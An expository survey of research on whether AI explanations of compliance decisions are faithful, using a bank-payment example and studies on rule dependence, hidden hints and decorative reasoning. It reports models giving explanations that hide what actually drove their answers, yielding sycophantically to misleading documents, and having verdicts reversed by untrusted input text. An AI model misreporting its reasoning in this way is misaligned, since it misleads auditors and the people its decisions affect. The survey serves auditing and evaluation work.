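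So the model could write much of the code once people had done much of the interpretation. In the full system, where a model also had to break down the rules, Li and colleagues traced 45% of the failures to that step. The tasks were also easier than the rulebooks as a whole, because the team had removed highly exceptional provisions and extremely ambiguous rules on which it could find no expert opinion. Newer models probably write better programs, but the tests can only measure agreement with the experts' reading of each rule, so they can't cover the ambiguous rules that had no such reading.

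### A correct account of an unlawful rule

Translating an organization's rule perfectly does not help if the rule itself is unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. The law based benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme's computer system compared the income people had reported with yearly income data from the tax office. If someone did not supply payslips or other details, the system spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as evidence of an overpayment.

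Suppose a person earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their average income over the year's 26 fortnights is $1,000 per fortnight. The system would calculate that they had failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and would demand money back.

A letter could have explained this calculation faithfully: "Your income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, but you reported none in these 13 fortnights." Every number in it would be correct, yet the person would owe nothing. In 2019, the government accepted in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

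The department's instructions called for averaging, so comparing the code with them would not have exposed the problem. Somebody had to compare the instructions with the statute. Like the letter about the mistyped $1,000 threshold, a letter that described the averaging would have shown a lawyer which step to challenge.

### Fixed templates and free text

Once a verdict is reached, a program has to put it and its grounds into words. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) lists the classical steps: decide what to say, put it in order, merge short facts into longer sentences, choose the words, replace some names with pronouns, and apply the grammar. A template, which is a prepared sentence with gaps for names and numbers, fixes most of these choices in advance. The bank's lawyers can check every template before any customer receives text made from it. *Pitwall* (2026), which describes a system that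 writes briefings on motor-racing strategy, calls a template generator "faithful by construction but rigid".

Free text from a language model reads more naturally and can adapt to the case, but nobody can approve every sentence in advance. Some systems therefore check each text automatically and use templates as a fallback. *Pitwall* does this when preparing training data. A large model writes a commentary, and a checker accepts it only if it makes at least one claim that the checker can test and none that the race data contradict. After repeated failures, a template replaces the commentary, so the model that will write the briefings never trains on text that failed the check.

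In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) applied the checks to the final explanations. In industrial monitoring, detectors decide whether an odd reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A language model then explains that decision in two or three sentences. A program accepts the text only if it names the cause that the detectors chose, uses only numbers from the evidence and recommends a suitable next check. The program also tests for contradictions, length and format. If the text fails, the operator gets a template instead.

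Four small and mid-sized models wrote 1,300 explanations, and 1,296 passed the check. Klymenko read 50 of those that passed and rated 46 faithful to the evidence. Three of the other four described growing noise in the readings as a constant error, which is a different fault. Two explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as how long a value had been stuck. Both passed because the number 40 was in the evidence. A bank's letter could wrongly refer to "our $14,000 limit" and pass the same check, because $14,000 is in the file as the payment amount.

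The detectors chose the wrong cause in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the error, as the checks required. Explanations should match the detectors' decision, but this means that good narration cannot correct errors in the formalization. Klymenko also had the models choose the cause themselves from the same evidence. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 90% for the detectors, which is a good reason to have the detectors make the decision and the model write the explanation.

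Results were less encouraging in *FAIRGate* (2026), which concerns a system that recommends items to users. Every explanation that a language model wrote freely made unsupported claims about fairness. When the model could describe only the system's audit record, the rate of unsupported claims fell to about 10%, but only 58% of the explanations met the paper's standard for faithfulness to the record. Neither system deals with law, where the grounds for a decision are harder to reduce to a list of permitted causes and numbers.

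### Choosing what to say

A program that explains decisions in sentences also has to select which grounds to mention. In Merhout and Inclezan's *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), a logic program selects the grounds for software agents that follow policies, and a Python program turns the result into sentences. The explanations are contrastive, giving as the reason for an action something undesirable that would otherwise have happened.

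Choosing the grounds for an explanation seems to be harder for a language model than wording it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had models explain refusals by rule systems, such as the US rules on who may live in public housing. Many applicants failed several independent rules. Three small models wrote explanations under several prompts, and each did best when the prompt contained every reason for the refusal, already worked out by a program. Prompts that told the models to find every reason themselves worked less well.

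The scoring method can hide such omissions. In an earlier study, Arunkumar scored explanations from a program that allows or blocks tool calls, which are requests to use other software. An explanation got full marks for recall if it completely covered any one sufficient reason. By that measure, a bank letter that mentioned only the listed payee would score as well as one that also mentioned the missing approval. A bank that wants both grounds in the letter has to ask for both and check that they are there.

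### Checking the conclusion against the verdict

Some solvers return their verdict with a certificate, evidence that a separate program can check. The certificate can be a set of true and false values that makes the whole formula true if the verdict is "satisfiable", or a proof that no such set exists if it is "unsatisfiable". Huang and Deng used formulas with only eight or ten variables, so their checker could confirm "unsatisfiable" by trying all 256 or 1,024 combinations.

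The certificate proves only that the verdict is right for the formula. It would be just as valid if the letter that a language model writes afterwards stated the opposite. In the payment case, the solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that the bank cannot make the payment. The language model could misinterpret "unsatisfiable" as "no violation found" and write a letter stating that the payment will go ahead.

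Huang and Deng compare three automatic checks for such reversals. The verdict check compares the verdict quoted in the letter with the solver's verdict. The consistency check compares the letter's conclusion with the verdict quoted in the letter. The conclusion check compares the letter's conclusion with the one that the solver's verdict implies. Here are three possible letters:

| Letter | Verdict check | Consistency check | Conclusion check |
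|---|---|---|---|
| "The result was 'prohibited'. We cannot send your payment." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The result was 'prohibited'. We will send your payment today." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "The result was 'permitted'. We will send your payment today." | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The verdict check uses only the quoted verdict, which is correct in the letter that reads "The result was 'prohibited'. We will send your payment today." It therefore cannot reject that letter without also rejecting the correct one. The consistency check does not use the solver's verdict, so it cannot distinguish a false report of "permitted" from a true report about some other payment. A check has to compare the letter's conclusion with the solver's actual verdict to catch every reversal without false alarms. Running both checks would also catch both bad letters, because together they link the conclusion to the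 solver's verdict.

A program that can make this comparison has already computed the right conclusion, so it can print that conclusion itself. Huang and Deng recommend this design because the language model then has no control over the conclusion. The bank's program would print "We cannot send your payment", and the model would write the rest. This also avoids having to find the conclusion in a free-form letter. A program could easily read the fixed two-line answers in Huang and Deng's experiments, but reading a free-form letter may take another language model, which can also make mistakes.

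With ordinary input, five small open models reporting solver results on random logic puzzles reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 answers, all from Llama-3.1-8B. Untrusted text in the input can also cause reversals, and warning the model about such text made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. Huang and Deng did not test frontier models or legal questions.

The guarantee holds only if the formula is right, and it covers only the conclusion. The explanation "We cannot send your payment because we have not verified your identity" would pass the conclusion check even if the bank had verified the customer long ago. To catch that error, a program would have to compare the stated reason with the trace, which shows that R1 fired because the bank had verified the customer.

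## Does the verdict depend on the rule the system was given?

A language model leaves no trace to check its explanation against. Suppose an officer has approved the $14,000 payment, so only R3 prohibits it. The model returns "not permitted" and cites R3. If it would have returned the same verdict without R3 in its input, then R3 made no difference to the verdict, and a letter that gives R3 as the reason is not faithful.

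An auditor should check whether the rule affected the verdict before testing the facts and steps that the explanation names. Rule dependence is how much a verdict changes when the supplied rule changes. Auditors can measure it without using the system's explanation, so they can also measure it in systems that return only a verdict.

### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, keep the case fixed and alter the rule in three ways:

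- Deletion leaves the rule blank.
- Swapping replaces it with a rule from another field of regulation, chosen at random.
- Negation changes "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". It applies only to rules that contain one of those words.

Write V(d, R) for the system's verdict on case d under rule R, and R′ for the altered rule. The sensitivity score for one alteration is:

- 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′)
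- 0 if V(d, R) = V(d, R′)

The researchers average these scores over alterations and cases. An average of 0 means the verdict never changed, and 1 means it always did.

In the payment case, suppose R3 reads "The bank must refuse a payment to a listed party" and R1 and R2 stay in place. The replacement rule is about storing customer records, and the negated rule counts as a permission. The table compares a rule engine with a crude model that refuses whenever the word "listed" appears in the file.

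| Alteration to R3 | Rule engine, officer approved | Rule engine, no approval | Crude model, officer approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Permitted (1) | Not permitted (0) | Not permitted (0) |
| Swapped | Permitted (1) | Not permitted (0) | Not permitted (0) |
| Negated | Permitted (1) | Not permitted (0) | Not permitted (0) |
| Average score | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The engine scores 0 on the unapproved payment, even if it checked R3 first and its trace cites only R3, because R2 also prohibits the payment. So a score of 0 counts against a system only if no other supplied rule leads to the same verdict. An auditor can choose cases where only one rule leads to the verdict, or alter all the relevant rules together.

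### Low sensitivity at 90% accuracy

Sadhu and colleagues took their cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset that pairs rules with scenarios and has labels based on enforcement texts. They sampled 200 cases, half of them violations where possible, from each of 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy, money laundering, cross-border payments and online platform policies. One domain had only 146 cases, so the total was 3,946.

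The prompt contained a rule, a scenario, and an instruction to answer with one word, "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". Four of the five models were general-purpose. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, is a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule | Deletion score | Swap score | Negation score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
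| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 91.6% | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

When the researchers deleted the rule, Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in about 6% of cases. Mistral and Qwen were slightly more accurate without the rule.

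The researchers compare the scores with a chance baseline. Let p be the share of "compliant" verdicts under the real rules and q the share under the altered ones. If the two verdicts on each case were unrelated, they would differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This probability is between 0.48 and 0.50 for the general-purpose models, far above their actual scores.

That comparison proves little, because the scenario stayed the same and any sensible system would give related verdicts. A hospital's privacy breach presumably does not violate a rule about electronic money, so a system that applied only the stated rule should have reversed most of its "non-compliant" verdicts when the rule was swapped. About half of all verdicts were "non-compliant", but swapping the rule changed only 8% to 12% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues did not work out the legally correct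 verdict under each altered rule, so it is uncertain how many more should have changed.

Llama Guard returned "compliant" for 98.5% of cases under the real rules and 99.6% under the altered ones, which gives a chance baseline of 0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015, or about 0.019. Its developers trained it on 14 fixed categories of harmful content, but the researchers put the regulation where the list of categories normally goes. Its near-random accuracy probably reflects this unfamiliar task, so the results are weak evidence about guard models that accept custom rules.

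### Activations and attempted remedies

A rule might affect a model's calculations without changing the verdict. To check for this, Sadhu and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a model computes at each stage of processing its input. They averaged the activations for compliant cases and for violating cases, and used the difference between the averages as a direction from "violating" to "compliant". They then scored each case by its position along that direction. Altering the rule moved the score by 13% to 23% of its average size in the four general-purpose models.

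The models may still have used the rule in their calculations. The measure covers one direction at one stage, at the last token of the input, and information about the rule could be elsewhere. The activation score can also move only slightly when the verdict changes. In the researchers' illustrated example, swapping or negating the rule reversed the verdict but moved the score by at most 7.9%.

The researchers then tried two remedies on the cases where no alteration had changed Llama-3.3-70B's verdict. In one, each model had to copy the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. In the other, the researchers pushed the two Llama models' activations toward "compliant" or "violating" while the models answered. No setting produced a significant improvement.

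Neither remedy could have raised accuracy much, since the Llama models were already right on about 92% of these cases. It is also unclear why pushing a model toward "compliant" would make it use the rule. Copying out the clause may have made verdicts depend on it more without making them more accurate, but the researchers would have missed this because they measured only accuracy.

### When the facts already settle the case

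The main objection to these results is that many cases can be decided without the rule. If a clinic posts patients' records online, a reader can recognize a violation without seeing any statute. A model that does the same may have learned what violations usually look like, and its verdict would not change if the rule were removed.

The same group had already found evidence for this in an audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). The group trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in cases from the same 20 domains, after removing the part of each case that stated the outcome. The classifier could predict most of the labels from the wording of the scenarios, without any rule. It scored 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it ranks every compliant case above every violation.

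*Verdict Without the Rule* partly answers the objection with a control that looks only at the cases each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the sample. Swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73% to 78% of them, and in all 49 of Llama Guard's. The models therefore do respond to the rule in some cases, which the low pooled scores don't show.

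These percentages make the control look stronger than it is. The chance baseline for these cases was also high, at 0.67 to 0.72 for the general-purpose models, and only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above it. Llama Guard's score of 1.00 equaled its baseline. The way the cases were selected also accounts for part of the result, because they were all cases where the verdict changed when the right rule was removed, and a swap removes the right rule too.

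Negation is a stricter test because it keeps the rule's subject and vocabulary but reverses what it requires. In the selected cases, it changed 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, no more than expected by chance. Perhaps the models responded more to the presence of a relevant rule than to its content, but each group had only 31 to 53 cases.

Another limitation is that the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or roughly two sentences, so the model never received any decisive clause that came later. All five models are also fairly small or old by current standards.

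Rule-dependence scores also vary with the data, so a bank would have to measure them on its own cases. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.318 with 78.6% accuracy on 387 cases from ContractNLI, the dataset of non-disclosure agreements. It scored 0.255 on two sets of tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, but its accuracy there was no better than chance.

### Cases that require both the rule and the facts

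The audit introduced a benchmark to rule out shortcuts. It contains 200 sets of four cases, made by pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one set, a bank may apply lighter identity checks to dormant accounts below certain limits. The account holds $2,500.

| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
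| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

In each set of four cases, each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither is enough on its own to determine the verdict. A system has to find the type of account in the scenario, look up its limit in the rule and compare that limit with the amount in the scenario. Guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of sets.

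Sadhu and colleagues mainly tested fast detectors, including guard models and probes that classify cases from another model's activations. Existing detectors stayed at or near chance, and the best probe they trained on the new cases got 11% of sets completely right. Llama-3.1-8B got no sets completely right when it answered in one word, but it solved about 74% of a sample of 40 sets when it wrote out its reasoning first. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the one-word format may explain some of the low sensitivity in *Verdict Without the Rule*. If a bank asked the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the verdict might depend more on the rule.

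Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), an independent group, found a similar benefit from reasoning in *LPG*. They gave models content and a list of safety policies, at least one of which the content violated. They then deleted only the violated policies, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to accept custom policies, switched in only 36%.

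Sadhu and colleagues built their own guard, also called LPG, to tie each verdict to a numbered policy. They tested it on violations from the crossed benchmark, adding irrelevant policies to the list. LPG cited the correct policy number 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced the violated rule with the version that permitted the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the 182 cases it had flagged. A bank could therefore get a letter that correctly cites R3 from a system that would have refused the payment even if R3 had allowed it.

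### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published the full deletion, swap and negation test on the strongest current models. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It had models judge records of AI agents' actions, first under a strict safety policy and then under a lenient one. The change of policy reversed 32% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across all five models, 515 of the 516 reversals went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

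These models clearly responded to the policy, although the researchers had deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a policy's strictness matters most. Some models also responded to changes that didn't alter the policy's meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy reversed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, beyond the reversals that occurred when the researchers repeated a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts reversed no more often after the move than when a prompt was repeated.

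Another test is to use invented laws, which a model cannot have memorized. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) used computer-generated statutes. For *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake wrote a fictional law on certifying spacecraft and gave the full text to Claude Opus 4.6, which decided 61 of 68 cases correctly in March 2026 and all but one in April. The researchers' company is developing a competing rule engine, so they had little reason to make the model look good. Accuracy this high on an unfamiliar law suggests that the model was using the supplied text.

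Newer models can also depend too much on supplied text. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check whether answers cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given only the two documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added an incomplete record that listed the old standards as still in force, Gemini caught one. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9.

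*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with EU law. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the paper's questions correctly from memory and 97.5% with the relevant documents. When the researchers altered the documents to mislead it, its accuracy fell to 14.0%, even though the prompt allowed it to discount misleading material. A model like this would probably apply the mistyped $1,000 limit in R2 as readily as a rule engine would.

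Greater sensitivity to a rule does not always bring verdicts closer to human judgment. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared models' judgments of policy compliance with human labels. The strongest judge model's agreement score fell to 0.460 when it was given the policy document, below the 0.688 that always answering "compliant" would have scored.

### Law that the model has memorized

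Suppose the bank deletes R3 and the model still refuses the payment because it learned about sanctions law in training. It would score 0, the same as the crude model that reacts to the word "listed". Yet its refusal could be legally valid, just as a lawyer who applies a statute from memory is still applying the law.

Memory is less helpful with R2, because the bank chose the $10,000 limit and can change it. Even public law changes, and a model may recall the wrong version. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases, without the court's reasoning, and asked them to name the provisions that applied. The cases came from around the time the 2021 Civil Code replaced several older laws. All nine models scored above 70% when the new code governed the case and below 25% when an older law did.

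In a separate quiz, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the new code or an earlier law 88% to 100% of the time, so their errors on the older cases were not simply due to missing knowledge of the older laws. A hint about checking which law applied raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on those cases from about 14% to about 50%.

Memory can also interfere when the model is given the text. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), one court opinion mentioned a violation of a numbered section of traffic law. Models often accepted the claim that the opinion described "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although it did not use those words. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) suggests a similar cause for errors on Korean law when models received only some of the relevant provisions.

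However, a model can fail to notice a missing authority for other reasons. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) had models choose which legal ruling a court was citing. Some questions left out the right ruling, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Demir also hid names and citations to test for memorization, and concluded that the models knew much of the case law but did not depend on that knowledge.

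Deleting a rule does not by itself show whether a model relies on law learned in training or reacts to suspicious words. A bank can learn more by changing the rule to one that neither would suggest. For example, it could raise the limit in R2 to $20,000 and test an unapproved $14,000 payment to a payee who is not on the list. A model that applies the supplied rule should now permit the payment.

If the model recalls the right version of a law from memory and applies it to the facts, it should count as applying the law, but not as applying the rule that the bank supplied. If it refused the payment because of sanctions law it had memorized, "The law prohibits payments to this payee" could be a faithful explanation, but "Rule R3 of our rulebook prohibits this payment" would not be.

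## Do the stated reasons and steps match what moved the model?

A model can follow the bank's rules and still misreport how it applied them. Suppose it refuses the $14,000 payment and writes: "The payee is on the list. R3 prohibits payments to listed parties. The payment is therefore not permitted." According to this explanation, the payee's listing influenced the verdict, and the model reached the verdict through these steps. An auditor can test whether the listing had an influence by changing the customer's file but not the rules. To test whether the model relied on the steps, the auditor can edit its written reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

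Researchers have mostly run these tests outside law, on tasks such as medical questions, arithmetic and film reviews, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations of compliance decisions.

### Necessary and sufficient facts

A fact is necessary if changing it alone would change the verdict. It is sufficient if it secures the verdict whatever the other facts are. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turned both ideas into scores. The researchers work at the bank BNY. Write M(x) for the model's original answer to the input x:

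- For the necessity score, they change only one factor, submit the new input three times and work out how often the answer differs from M(x).
- For the sufficiency score, they keep that factor, remove the others, submit the new input three times and work out how often the answer is still M(x).

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table below shows what they can and cannot detect in the payment case when a rule engine evaluates all three rules. The customer's identity stays verified throughout. The engine treats a missing approval record as no approval and a missing payee as unlisted.

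| Fact | Verdict if only this fact changes | Necessity | Verdict if the other two are blank | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payee is on the list | Not permitted, because of R2 | 0 | Not permitted, because of R3 | 1 |
| The amount is $14,000 | Not permitted, because of R3 | 0 | Not permitted, because of R2 | 1 |
| No officer has approved | Not permitted, because of R3 | 0 | Permitted | 0 |

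No single fact is necessary for the verdict, because either prohibition is enough on its own. An auditor who used only the necessity score would conclude that the listing had no influence, although R3 fired because of it. The verdict changes only if the auditor alters two facts together, such as the listing and the approval. Testing every pair takes far more work, since a file with 18 facts has 153 pairs.

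The sufficiency score does detect the listing, but it depends on what the auditor leaves in the file. The amount scores 1 only because the engine treats a blank approval as a refusal to approve, so strictly the amount is sufficient only in combination with the missing approval. If the auditor had also blanked the identity check, R1 would not have fired and the engine would have refused for lack of any permission, so even the customer's phone number would have scored 1.

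Like trial payments, the scores cannot show whether an engine stops at R2 or R3, so a letter that cites the wrong one of two sufficient grounds would pass. Pawar and colleagues do not claim to recover a model's internal reasoning.

### Two tests at a bank

Pawar and colleagues applied the scores to two tasks, neither of which involved law. In one, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, using a profile with 18 factors such as age, income and financial goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a message to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each message combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages of different types, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. The researchers made up 100 inputs for each task.

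The models had to pick from a fixed list the three factors that most influenced the answer, and rank them. In the prompt, the researchers told them to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it. The researchers count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

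| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a message |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor had a higher necessity score than a cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor had a higher sufficiency score than a cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 means the stated order matches the scores exactly, and −1 means it is reversed. With three factors, swapping two adjacent factors gives 0.5, so the average explanation for an advisor was less accurate than one with a single such swap.

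The percentages for advisors look worse than they are because they compare the strongest of 15 uncited factors with the weakest of the three cited ones, so one poor choice is enough to fail. The message task is easier because a message usually has at most one uncited factor. The averages are more informative. When the model chose an advisor, the strongest uncited factor had an average necessity of 0.698, almost as high as the factor the model put first (0.731) and well above the second (0.583) and third (0.482).

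In the message task, jailbreak attempts, which are efforts to get a model to break its safety rules, appeared in the models' explanations more often than any other risk. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the rating. A compliance team that read only the explanations might spend its time on the wrong risk.

Some of the measured influence came from wording. When the researchers replaced a passage with another of the same type, the rating changed about 31% to 33% of the time, counting one-point changes, even though the risk was supposed to be the same. A necessity score of 0.3 in this task is therefore weak evidence that the type of risk mattered.

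More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. Without reasoning, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of advisor explanations. The rate fell to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. The message-task rate fell from 25% to 3%. But the order of the named factors did not improve steadily. For advisors, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

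### Influences that the explanation never mentions

Pawar and colleagues could test only the factors on their lists. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) look for influences more broadly. They use a second language model to identify the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or gender, and rewrite the question with one concept changed.

In one example, based on earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose Candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

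Matton and colleagues give each concept two scores. The causal effect measures how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes, averaged over the alternative values:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For the nurse question, the swap changes the answers from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, which gives about 0.42. The other score is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. For gender, it is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two scores across all concepts in the question. It is high if the model mentions influential concepts often and others rarely.

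The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions about social bias and medicine. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others misreported which medical evidence had affected the answer. These models are old now, and none of the questions were about law. But a bank could use the same method to check whether a payee's nationality affects refusals that cite only the list. A rule engine with the bank's three rules could not have this problem, because none of them uses nationality.

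Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did test legal judgments in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*. They measure interactions between phrases in the input, which are effects that phrases have only in combination. Suppose "$14,000" and "no officer has approved" each leave a model's score for "not permitted" unchanged on their own, but together raise it by five points. That increase is an interaction between the two phrases, and a lawyer would expect it from R2. If the same increase came from "$14,000" and the payee's surname, the model would be using a pattern with no basis in the rules.

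Chen and colleagues compared such patterns with human knowledge of the law. They found that a significant portion of the patterns behind a judgment could be misleading or irrelevant even when the model's text appeared correct. This is the most direct evidence from law that a correct-looking judgment can rest on bad grounds. The finding is about what moved the judgment, so an auditor would still have to compare those patterns with the model's written reasons.

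A related paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), explains that when the law allows more than one outcome, an irrelevant pattern may determine which acceptable judgment the model reaches, a choice that normally belongs to the judge. Checking whether the result was legally permissible would not reveal this. The bank's officer has similar discretion under R2.

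### Hidden hints

In an older test, described in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer and its explanation did not mention the cue, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. For the payment case, an auditor could add the sentence "The branch manager thinks this payment is permitted". If the verdict changed to "permitted" and the only reason given was that the bank had verified the customer, the explanation would have left out what changed the verdict.

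In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Among the cases where a model had used a hint, the share in which its written reasoning revealed the hint was often below 20%.

Such tests can prove that an explanation left something out, but only if the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Newer models mostly ignore the hints, and Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model ignores the branch manager's opinion, the test shows that this opinion does not sway the model, but not whether the model would report something that did.

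The test might work again with better hints. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost all the outdated citations after the researchers added an incomplete record. An auditor could plant a similar record and check whether the explanation mentions that the model relied on it.

### Removing the written steps

The tests so far change what the model reads, while others change the reasoning it has written. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had 16 models reason step by step, then asked for the answer again with one sentence removed at a time, and also with each sentence alone. Here, necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that produce the same answer on their own. The study covers six kinds of task, none of them legal. The table gives results for two of them, judging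 whether film reviews are positive and solving school mathematics problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

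On medical questions, removing a sentence from Claude Opus's reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't improve accuracy much and its steps don't affect the answer. They conclude that most of the models they tested produce decorative reasoning, and that training models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, makes the steps affect the answer.

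The low scores are easier to believe than the high ones. A film review has two possible labels, so a model guessing at random would repeat its original answer about half the time. Given the whole review and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini repeated its answer only 1.6% of the time. The software probably failed to find an answer in many replies and counted them as changes. Basu and Chakraborty found one error of this kind, and after they corrected how the software read Claude Opus's answers about news topics, the model's necessity score fell from 73% to 3.5%.

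The low scores have another possible explanation. The prompt included the original question as well as the remaining sentences. GPT-5.4 can easily tell whether a short review is positive, so it could have ignored the edited reasoning and worked out the answer again. Its answer would then stay the same whichever sentence was deleted, even if that sentence had influenced the answer the first time.

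The steps may matter more on harder questions. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, Claude Opus's necessity score was 35%, compared with 3% for reviews with a single signal. Compliance cases often have conflicting signals too, as the payment case does.

When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to say why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A bank that demanded more detailed reasons might get a longer explanation whose steps had little more effect on the verdict.

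### Redundant steps and unused steps

Removing single steps has the same weakness as changing single facts. Suppose a model writes:

1. The payee is on the list, so R3 prohibits the payment.
2. The amount is above $10,000 and no officer has approved it, so R2 prohibits the payment.

If two sentences each support the refusal, an auditor can delete either one and the other will still support it. Both sentences therefore score 0 for necessity, even if the model used both. To find out whether the model used them, the auditor would have to delete them together and also prevent the model from working out the same points again from the file.

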